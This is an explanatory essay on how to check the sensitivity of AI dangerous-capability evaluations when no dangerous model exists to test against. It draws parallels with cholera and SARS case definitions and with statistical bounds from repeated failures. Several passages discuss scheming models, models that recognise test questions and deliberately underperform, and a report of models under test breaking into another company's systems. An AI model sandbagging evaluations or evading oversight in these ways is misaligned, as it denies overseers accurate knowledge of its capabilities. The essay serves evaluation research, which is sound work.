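# Validating dangerous capability evaluations before any positive examples exist

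## What validating a test requires, and what is missing here

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Most concern biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, usually before release, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent specialists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates the pace. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, and sent a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

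A dangerous capability test can be wrong, and the usual way to find out how often is to try it on cases where the answer is already known. Some of the most worrying capabilities have not yet been found in any AI system. For these, a developer can measure how often its test wrongly flags a harmless model, but not how often it misses a dangerous one, because there is no known dangerous model to try it on.

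*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives an invented example. A company worries that its new model could coach a small group of people, with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, through making a dangerous pathogen. Testing this directly would be unsafe, so the company gives the model short descriptions of virology experiments and asks it multiple-choice troubleshooting questions. Science undergraduates score 60%. Before running the test, the company commits to treating a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, and a score of 60% or more as weak evidence that it has the skill, which calls for further testing. The company then decides whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards first, or hold it back.

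The quiz in this example is a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task that an evaluation uses in place of the harmful one. The 60% line is a threshold, the level of capability, or the test score that represents it, at which a developer must act. In biology, developers are converging on a threshold of uplift to non-experts, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources alone. A rule-out is a conclusion from poor test results that a model lacks the capability. The company would draw that conclusion from a score of, say, 45%.

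But a capable model can score poorly if elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Luca Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, cites a study by the start-up FutureHouse in which AI models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at fixing faulty laboratory protocols. FutureHouse had let the humans use tools but had given the models none. Refusals can also hide a model's capability, so it helped that SecureBio's testers worked with, among others, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological safeguards removed.

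### The two-by-two table

Medicine has a settled procedure for checking a test. Investigators give the test to a group of people and separately establish who has the disease, using the best independent method available, called the reference standard. They then place each person in one of four cells of a table, according to whether the test result was positive or negative and whether the person has the disease by the reference standard.

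Cholera makes a good worked case because the test is so simple. During an epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) counts as a suspected case any patient over five years old with acute watery diarrhoea, with or without vomiting. Nadri, Sauvageot and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Public-Health Utility of Clinical Case Definitions*, checked that definition against laboratory culture, in which technicians try to grow the cholera bacterium from a patient's sample. They had culture results for 5,084 patients from seven African countries. Scaled to 1,000 patients aged five and over, their published rates give these rounded counts:

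| | Culture finds cholera | Culture finds no cholera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits the definition** | 333 (caught) | 589 (false alarms) | 922 |
| **Does not fit** | 26 (missed) | 52 (correctly cleared) | 78 |
| **Total** | 359 | 641 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that a test flags. Here it flagged 333 of 359, which Nadri and colleagues report as 92.7%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which was 52 of 641, or 8.1%. The other 589 patients without cholera were false positives. The definition therefore flags nearly everyone, whether or not they have cholera. Sensitivity and specificity were similar, at 94.0% and 6.1%, when the researchers applied the same symptoms to children aged one to four, whom the WHO definition leaves out.

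A clinician assessing a patient needs the predictive value, which is the chance that a patient who fits the definition has cholera, or that one who does not fit it is free of cholera. The positive predictive value here is 333 of 922, or 36.1%. Since 35.9% of the whole group had cholera, fitting the definition barely raises a patient's chance of having it. The negative predictive value is 66.6%, so a third of the patients who did not fit the definition had cholera.

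Predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

*Identifying the Most Sensitive and Specific Sign and Symptom Combinations for Cholera* (Lucien, Schaad and colleagues, 2015) found the bacterium in 62.7% of samples from Haiti, where the same WHO definition had a positive predictive value of 72.8%. Putting Haiti's 62.7% into the formula with the African sensitivity and specificity gives about 63%, so most of the gap between 36% and 73% comes from cholera being more common among the Haitian patients. The rest comes from the higher specificity in Haiti, 43.1%. By contrast, *Clinical surveillance systems obscure the true cholera infection burden* estimates that only about one in ten suspected cases in Sitakunda, Bangladesh, was cholera.

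Even the African table probably contains errors, because culture misses some cases. Nadri and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 66% for culture. If that figure is right and culture gives no false positives, about 544 patients had cholera rather than the 359 confirmed, and the table wrongly counts about 185 people as negative. *Estimating the proportion of clinically suspected cholera cases*, a review of 119 studies that corrects for laboratory errors of this kind, puts the average share of suspected cases that are truly cholera at 52%, with an uncertainty range of 24% to 80%.

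A test's measured accuracy also depends on which patients are included. Children aged one to four made up 21% of the confirmed cases in the African study. If they are counted, the WHO definition as written, with its age limit, catches only about 73% of confirmed cases. Specificity was low partly because clinicians already suspected cholera in everyone who entered the study. If the researchers had added healthy villagers, few of whom would have had watery diarrhoea, specificity would have risen steeply with no change to the definition.

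### The empty column

For an AI evaluation, models take the place of patients. A positive example is a system known, by evidence outside the test, to have the capability the test looks for. Where there are none, the table looks like this:

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Test flags it** | empty | false alarms, which testers can count |
| **Test does not flag it** | empty | correct clearances, which testers can count |

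Sensitivity can be estimated only from positives, and that column is empty. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about software that scans records of AI agents' work for problems. Only the number of labelled positives matters for estimating the software's sensitivity, and when positives are rare, finding enough of them may be the main difficulty. A few positives give a loose lower bound, but with none, testers cannot estimate sensitivity however many harmless models they add.

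False alarms can be measured if people agree that certain systems lack the capability. They will agree most easily about old, weak models, but those will rarely set off a test. The harder cases are models that know a great deal of biology but still could not guide a novice through the practical work. Righetti describes a test by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in which leading models answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything online. He argues that this did not show the models could teach a layperson to make a weapon, since laboratory work takes much more than recalling facts. Deciding whether the high score was a false alarm would have required a reference standard, and there was none.

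Righetti does sketch what one might look like: a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. He notes that someone would still have to decide whether a 5% success rate was alarming, or only a 50% one. The column headings in the cholera table came from a laboratory result, but for AI, people have to agree on what "has the capability" means before they can sort any model into a column.

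Without models known to have the capability, the test's predictive values can't be calculated either, and the negative predictive value is the one a company about to release a model most needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives its model a 20% chance of having the capability before any testing, and that its test clears 90% of models that lack it. If the test does not flag the model and its sensitivity is 95%, the chance that the model has the capability drops to about 1.4%. With a sensitivity of 50%, it drops only to about 12%. With a sensitivity of 10%, it stays at 20%, so the company has learned nothing. The company could not tell which of these tests it had, because all three would give the same results on the harmless models available.

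Every rule-out therefore includes a claim about the test's sensitivity, usually supported by argument. For the troubleshooting quiz, the argument is that answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding real laboratory work, so a model that could guide the work would surely pass the quiz. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the quiz would miss very few dangerous models, which no one can yet check. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that safety arguments of this kind often rely on two premises: that a model which shows no sign of a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself.

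Either premise can be wrong. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among the industry body's member developers, points out that testers may pick the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats might still help someone in a way the test didn't cover. A model might also fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released a few months later. The survey also says that developers often do too little to check whether their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

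### What a miss costs, and what a false alarm costs

No test avoids both kinds of error, and reducing one often increases the other. The WHO has a stricter cholera definition for places where the disease is not known to be present. In the Haitian data, this definition had a specificity of 74.2%, against 43.1% for the epidemic definition, but its sensitivity was only 63.1%, so it missed more than a third of the cases. The better definition depends on the consequences of each mistake. Nadri and colleagues observe that a highly sensitive definition helps health workers detect outbreaks in time, which matters for a disease that can spread so quickly, while poor specificity can lead them to intervene too much or send resources to the wrong place. The WHO made the same trade-off with the age limit, leaving out young children to avoid spending resources on investigating routine infant diarrhoea.

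With AI, the consequences of a missed capability and a false alarm can differ far more. A missed capability could contribute to mass casualties, and a company that has published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, often cannot reverse that decision. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may err towards sending too many models on for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests.

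That reasoning holds as long as a flag leads only to more tests. Righetti considers the steps that might come later, such as locking down the weights, strengthening the model's refusals, and perhaps pausing development. Those steps have serious downsides for the company and for everyone who would have benefited from the model, and he doubts that decision-makers will take them based on a test whose positive results prove little. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 1%. But a company can't work out that chance after a negative result without knowing the test's sensitivity.

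### Where positive examples exist

Real positive examples now exist in at least one field, hacking. In one case, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Carter Musheno recounts in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Musheno contrasts this with biology, where AI can offer sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot replace the materials and physical experiments.

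CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. This is evidence of worrying use, but it does not establish that the models gave those scientists an ability they lacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does treat the model as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones. However, that judgement draws on the company's own evaluations, so using it to validate them would be circular.

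Researchers in several fields have had to work without positive examples and have found partial substitutes. Statisticians calculate what a run of failed attempts can show. Outbreak investigators write provisional case definitions, then check them against a reliable laboratory test once one exists. Laboratories use stand-in and spiked samples, and alarm system operators plant artificial signals in their data. AI researchers train models to hide an ability and then check whether a test finds it, or run human trials to compare proxy tasks with real performance. They can now also reassess earlier hacking evaluations in light of the first real cases.

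## Statistical argument: what a run of failed attempts can show

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 29 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt were 10%, it would fail all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of error, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 10%. With 28 failures they could not quite say this, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 28 attempts 5.2% of the time.

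If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers need enough attempts to bring that chance down to 5%.

| To put the success rate below | Failures needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

After *n* failures and no successes, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so lowering that limit tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this idea to a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand known as the rule of three.

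If people agree that a model has the capability when it succeeds on at least 1% of attempts, then 299 attempts will flag any such model at least 95% of the time. This gives a figure for sensitivity without requiring a dangerous model. Whether it solves the problem of the missing positive examples depends on what the attempts were and whether 1% is the right threshold.

The limit is hard to choose. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who can recognize a success and keep trying has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Developers also tend to define their thresholds in words rather than as rates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the abstractness of these thresholds among the main difficulties in deciding whether a model has reached one.

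### "Cannot do it" as a hypothesis test

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns the claim that a model can't do something into a formal test. The test sets a safety limit, *p*₀, on the model's success rate, *p*, and counts *k* successes in *n* independent trials. The starting assumption is that *p* is at or above *p*₀, and the developer has to overturn it. The test is one-sided because the only conclusion of interest is that *p* is below *p*₀.

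The 5% caps the risk of clearing a model whose success rate is at or above the limit. It does not measure the test's power, which is how often the test clears a model that is below the limit. With a limit of 10% and the rule "29 attempts, no successes", a model that never succeeds always passes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time passes about 75% of the time, and one that succeeds 5% of the time passes only 23% of the time, although both are below the limit. Testers can increase the power by making more attempts and allowing some successes. If they make 46 attempts and allow one success, the risk of a wrong clearance is still under 5%, and the model with the 1% success rate passes 92% of the time.

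A test can also be too small to show that a model's success rate is below a given threshold. After 20 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, so 20 attempts cannot show that it is below 10%. Small human trials have the same limitation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

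Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, checked eight public test suites. Most of them measure how often a model produces harmful output, not how skilled it is, but the same arithmetic applies. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a single harmful output 59% of the time, and through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time. Even the largest suite has only 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output at that rate. At a rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites are large enough. Kaur therefore argues against dismissing such tests altogether, since they can rule out common failures, though not rare ones. These calculations use assumed harm rates because published estimates are sparse.

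Running hundreds of attempts is expensive when each one is a long task, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, based on Wald's sequential probability ratio test, in which testers look at the results as they come in. After each attempt, the testers divide the probability of the results so far under some low success rate by their probability under the limit. If the low rate is 1% and the limit is 10%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90) and each success divides it by ten. For a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model and a 10% risk of wrongly failing to, they clear it when the ratio reaches 18 and give up when it falls to about 0.1. Clearing the model takes 31 straight failures, compared with 46 attempts for the fixed test with enough power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability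 is truly absent.

The saving depends on the low rate the testers picked. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of driver-assistance systems, says that an earlier proposal derived this rate arbitrarily, and notes that the rate has a large effect on how much testing is needed. In the example above, changing the low rate from 1% to 5% raises the number of consecutive failures needed from 31 to 54, even with the same safety limit.

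The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has an early-stopping tool, optstop, which ends an evaluation when the estimate of a model's score is precise enough or has stopped improving, rather than when the score falls below a limit. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine settings while barely changing the scores. But AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluation was looking for. The tool therefore requires an estimate five times as precise when the estimated success rate is under 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

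Developers also test for many capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten tests is allowed 0.5%. Testers then need 528 failures instead of 299 to conclude that a success rate is below 1%. The Simes correction is less strict. It holds the strongest result to 0.5%, the next strongest to 1%, and so on up to 5% for the weakest.

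### What the arithmetic assumes about the attempts

All these numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent, and test questions rarely are. Authors often write them in families, from a template or as paraphrases of each other, and a model that fails one will tend to fail the others in the same family. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 299 questions provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. If the model had no successes, the upper bound on its success rate would then be roughly 3% instead of 1%.

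The published numbers may not allow this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were affected. Kaur can put the share of problem prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, but can't recover the share of problem responses, which is closer to what a user would encounter. Expert testers create a similar problem when they adapt each question to the last answer. Kaur counts a hundred such questions as one trial, and thinks a second would require a different person to start from scratch.

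The test tasks also have to represent the tasks that matter. A zero score bounds the model's success rate only on tasks drawn from the same pool, and extending that bound to other tasks requires a further argument. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave differently in some rare context. If the number of test queries multiplied by the chance that each one hits that context is around one or less, testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one, even if they adapt their queries as they go. Looking inside the model can overcome this limit. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask more generally when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. When the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much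 those environments differ.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to draw out an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the pattern among the most dangerous queries to forecast behaviour over billions of queries after release. This avoids running billions of tests, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that future queries resemble past ones. These assumptions are more plausible for ordinary use than for someone's first serious attempt to make a weapon.

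Each attempt must also be the model's best, because a thousand failures with poor tools are evidence only about how the model performs with those tools. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what the newest models can do in long tasks. More repetitions at the same budget would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

### When the harder tests do not exist

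Some tests miss a capability because they are too easy to reveal it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity, *y*, and orders the tests along it. An AI system's true level is *y*ₜ, and the testers' estimate of it is the highest level at which any test has found a danger. In this model, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high.

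How well the tests cover each level is given by a sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), the rate at which they detect a system that can reach level *y*. The chance that the estimate comes out no higher than some level *y* is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* up to *y*ₜ.

We add up the detection rate over all the levels between *y* and the truth. The larger the total, the less likely the testers' estimate is to fall that far short.

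In the paper's example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. With a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, there is only about an 8% chance that the tests will still have missed the crossing by the time AI systems reach 10. If nobody has built good tests above level 6 and the rate there is only 0.1, the total rate between 5 and 10 falls from 2.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance exceeds 80%. Better tests just above the threshold help considerably. With the threshold at 5 and a rate of 2 up to level 6, the chance of a miss is about 10%, even though testing above level 6 is still poor.

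Testers may also be late to detect that systems have crossed a danger threshold. If danger rises by one level per time step and the detection rate is constant, the expected delay is 1.5 steps at a rate of 0.5 and half a step at a rate of 2. The estimate trails the true level by a steady amount, then falls further behind once systems outgrow the tests. Bova and colleagues think competition could cause this growing gap. Companies pay for good tests early on, cut back as competition intensifies, and see accurate results for long enough to trust them. The researchers suggest splitting a testing budget between dangers close to the current estimate and more severe ones, because errors accumulate if testers focus only on the nearby dangers, and testers get little warning before a distant threshold if they test only for that.

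The percentages come from illustrative inputs and do not measure how often real evaluations miss capabilities. Calculating real percentages would require knowing *r*(*y*), which at the severe end of the scale would take positive examples. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and concluded that inferring detection rates from them would be difficult. They also point out that real tests give false positives, which their model leaves out, and that the rate of misses may change as systems become more capable.

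### Lower bounds and upper bounds

For a model that already exists, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) names three further assumptions a developer has to make before treating failed tests as evidence of safety.

- **Threat modelling.** The evaluators have thought of every route by which the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy task validity.** A model that fails the proxy task could not succeed at the real one, as the argument for the troubleshooting quiz took for granted.
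- **Elicitation.** The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as anyone else could.

Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) depends heavily on its threat model. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, and ran tests to show that the model lacked at least one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers accepted that the tests were thoughtful but found that the company had not established the need for such stealth. They pointed to two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012, a bad software release lost the trading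 firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Because these were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, they do not prove that a scheming model could cause severe harm without stealth. But they do undercut the company's premise that ordinary oversight keeps people from causing severe harm. If that premise is wrong, the model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

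Proxy tasks can be badly chosen in the other direction too. David Duvenaud, who worked on evaluations at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that guesses someone's password just by looking at them. Success would be frightening, but failure doesn't mean that a model is harmless (Duvenaud, 2024, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*).

Developers also use today's tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model, which Barnett and Thiergart say requires further assumptions. Dangerous capabilities must have precursors, lesser abilities that a model is bound to acquire first. Evaluators must have good tests for these precursors and run them often enough to detect the precursors before the dangerous capabilities appear. They must also track everything that makes models more capable, including data, algorithms and computing power, and use this to make accurate forecasts.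 Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible, but they see no way at present to show that there will be a gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability, or that it will be large enough. The two might appear together if they have a common cause. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate.

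Their follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, goes further, arguing that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability but failing one does not set an upper bound, since more training, better tools or a new way of prompting might let the model succeed. The paper's main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model succeeded 5% of the time in the original benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. When researchers on the Naptime project gave it better supporting software, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and every time when it could try repeatedly. If the first team had run the benchmark ten thousand times, they would have had a very narrow confidence interval around 5%, but it would not have shown how much better software could improve the result.

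### The case for relying on failures anyway

The best reply builds on Barnett and Thiergart's concession that evaluators can judge the risk of misuse without finding the limit of what a model can do. They need only get more out of it than an attacker could, and they may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on the dangerous task. This seems achievable when the attacker is an amateur, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations achieve it. It is much harder when the attacker is a state, and evaluators lose most of their advantage once a company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Getting more out of a model than an attacker could also doesn't help evaluators judge the risk from a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

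*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart by recommending that companies treat the results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin above them. *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise considers an argument from inability strong when the margin is large. For example, few people would worry that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, might cause a catastrophe if given better tools. It is harder to say how large the margin must be for a model nearer the danger threshold. The jump from 5% to 71% would have exceeded most margins. Margins also shrink as models improve, which is why *Safety Cases* rates the approach as strong for now but weak in the long run. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities.

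Tests cannot give upper bounds, but a decision-maker can also do without one, since a failure on a sensitive test makes danger much less likely if the test also has a low false-alarm rate. Kaur's figures for a whole testing campaign show how much the false-alarm rate matters. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of safe ones, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

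This reply is sound as far as it goes, but the 90% figure needs evidence. Kaur says that estimating it requires a positive example to try the procedure on, and that without one a null result "cannot be weighed at all". According to Kaur, laboratories do build models for this purpose, but almost none report how often their procedure catches them. A figure obtained this way may also be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test. So for capabilities with no natural positive examples, the statistical argument still needs a positive example or a convincing stand-in, even though it was meant to replace them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

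### How a success can mislead

Even the lower bound needs an assumption. To conclude from a model's correct answers that it can help make a weapon, testers have to assume that its performance carries over to new questions. A look-up table that held only the questions in a biological weapons test and an expert answer to each would get a perfect score. Testers who saw only its answers would conclude that it had a dangerous capability, even though it could not answer any question outside the test.

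No real model is just a look-up table, but a milder version of the problem is fairly common. Test questions and their answers end up in training data, and the model's score rises without a matching rise in skill. Testers can guard against this by keeping their questions secret or by writing new ones, which a look-up table could not answer.

In the opposite case, a model recognises the test and passes those questions to a weaker part of itself, while using its full ability everywhere else. New questions don't help if the model can recognise them as test questions too, because it could fail 299 of them, or 29,956, and still have the capability.

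## Outbreak practice: writing and revising a case definition before the cause is known

When a new disease appears, health officials have to decide whom to count and isolate before anyone can test for it. They use a case definition, which is a set of written criteria for who counts as a case, and treat it as provisional until they know the cause or have a reliable test. They have one advantage over AI evaluators, because real cases already exist among the people with fevers and coughs. But nobody can yet identify those cases, so officials can't tell how many their criteria miss.

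### Criteria and tiers

A case definition usually combines clinical signs with limits on time and place and some form of exposure, such as contact with a known patient. Officials add a laboratory result once a test exists. The first US definition of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease that spread from southern China in early 2003, had everything except the laboratory result. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, started using it on 17 March 2003, five days after the WHO's global alert. Schrag, Brooks and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003*, list its criteria:

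- a respiratory illness of unknown cause that began on or after 1 February 2003
- a temperature above 38°C, together with respiratory symptoms
- in the ten days before the illness, either travel to an area with known or suspected community spread of SARS, or close contact with a suspected SARS patient or a sick traveller from such an area

The contact criterion refers back to the case definition. If doctors wrongly suspected one person of having SARS, relatives who caught the same cold could become suspected cases too. CDC addressed this in May by allowing health departments to drop people whose only link to SARS was a patient they had since excluded.

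Officials also sort cases by how certain the diagnosis is. The WHO called a SARS case probable if an X-ray or autopsy showed pneumonia or respiratory distress, and suspect if it met the other criteria without that evidence. A case is confirmed only if a laboratory also finds the pathogen or the body's response to it. A high score on the troubleshooting quiz described earlier is something like a suspect case, since it only justifies further testing.

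Early definitions are often broad on purpose. CDC's *Preliminary Clinical Description of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) called the SARS definition then in use "broad and necessarily nonspecific". Muller, McGeer and colleagues explain in *Clinical Trials and Novel Pathogens* (2004) that health authorities accept this lack of specificity so that they miss few contagious people. Missing even one could be serious, because one person with SARS sometimes started a long chain of infections, as Schrag and colleagues note of Toronto, Hong Kong and elsewhere. In its 2 April update, *Outbreak of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), CDC planned to keep criteria that favoured finding infectious people until it had a confirmatory test.

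### SARS in the United States

CDC revised its definition within five days. From 22 March, its *Updated Interim U.S. SARS Case Definition* (2003) required that the patient's temperature had been measured, and counted a place as affected only if SARS was spreading in the wider community. CDC listed Hong Kong, Guangdong province, Hanoi and Singapore. The WHO also included places where SARS had spread only to health workers or within households.

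CDC kept changing the list of travel areas in its case definition. On 29 March, it replaced Guangdong with the whole of mainland China. Schrag and colleagues report that within hours staff had added patients who had visited other provinces to the national count, and mainland China soon became the most common travel exposure. These patients became cases because of the new definition, not because they had become sicker.

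CDC was slower to add Toronto. Doctors there recognised an outbreak on 13 March, and the city had 149 cases by the end of the month, according to Muller and colleagues. CDC listed it on 18 April, in its *Updated Interim U.S Case Definition of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003), after members of a religious community fell seriously ill following a large gathering in the city. One Pennsylvania resident who had attended the community's events was already in hospital with pneumonia and had antibodies to the new virus. For those five weeks, the definition was loose about symptoms, but someone who returned ill from Toronto could qualify only through close contact with a suspected patient or with a sick traveller from a listed area. Laboratories eventually confirmed SARS in eight Americans, two of whom had been to Toronto.

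On 20 May, after more than 30 days without new cases in Toronto, CDC lifted its travel alert for the city and set an end date after which new illnesses among travellers from there would no longer count. The *Updated Interim U.S. Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (CDC, 2003) records that CDC removed the end date four days later because SARS was spreading in Toronto again. Under the same notice, travellers from Toronto counted only if they had fallen ill on or after 23 April. Read literally, that rule would have excluded the Pennsylvania patient on travel grounds. By July, CDC had changed the starting date to 1 April.

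Schrag and colleagues date CDC's adoption of the WHO's suspect and probable tiers to 29 April, although the notice of 18 April already sorted US cases that way. The larger change on 29 April was the addition of laboratory criteria, since researchers had by then traced SARS to a new coronavirus. CDC's *Updated Interim Surveillance Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003) labels each case as laboratory-confirmed, negative or indeterminate. A case could be confirmed by detecting antibodies, the virus's genetic material or the virus itself. Ruling out SARS was harder because a test for the virus could easily miss it, so a case counted as negative only if blood taken more than 21 days after the illness began contained no antibodies. An early negative result was weak evidence that a patient didn't have SARS, much as a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks a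 capability when testers have given it poor tools.

At first, people stayed in the case count even after a valid negative result. By 21 May, 116 of the 355 people counted as US cases had tested negative by this standard. CDC, which reported these figures in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), acknowledged there that its definition had low specificity and captured many people unlikely to have SARS.

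### Excluding people with another explanation

From the start, the case definition had covered only illness "of unknown cause", which excluded some patients. By 2 April, health officials had dropped people who turned out to have influenza or a bacterial infection, and others whose full medical history showed no fever or respiratory symptoms. In May, CDC revised the definition to explicitly allow health departments to exclude anyone whose illness another diagnosis could fully explain. They could consider how strong the exposure to SARS had been, how specific the test for the other diagnosis was, and whether the course of the illness fitted that diagnosis.

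This rule could not clear everyone without SARS because, as CDC noted, 40% to 60% of people with pneumonia never get a definite cause, even after extensive testing. The rule could also exclude a real case, because people can have two infections at once. After the outbreak, CDC tested stored samples from 201 suspect and probable patients for other infections and found that 95 of the patients had at least one. Only two of the eight confirmed SARS patients had adequate samples. One of those two also showed signs of a recent influenza B infection, so a doctor who stopped at the influenza result would have missed a case of SARS.

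On 26 June, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which works with CDC on case definitions, allowed health departments to exclude patients whose late blood samples contained no SARS antibodies. CDC's July update, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), explains that more than 95% of SARS patients develop detectable antibodies. The rule removed 207 of the 418 cases on the list, as CDC announced in a press release, *Update to SARS Case Definition Reduces US Cases by Half* (2003).

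In the count that CDC (2003) released when it added the laboratory criteria, all the confirmed cases were also probable cases.

| Date of count | Latest change to the definition | Suspect | Probable | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | All of mainland China listed | 77 | 23 | 100 | no test yet |
| 29 April | Laboratory criteria added | 222 | 52 | 274 | 6 |
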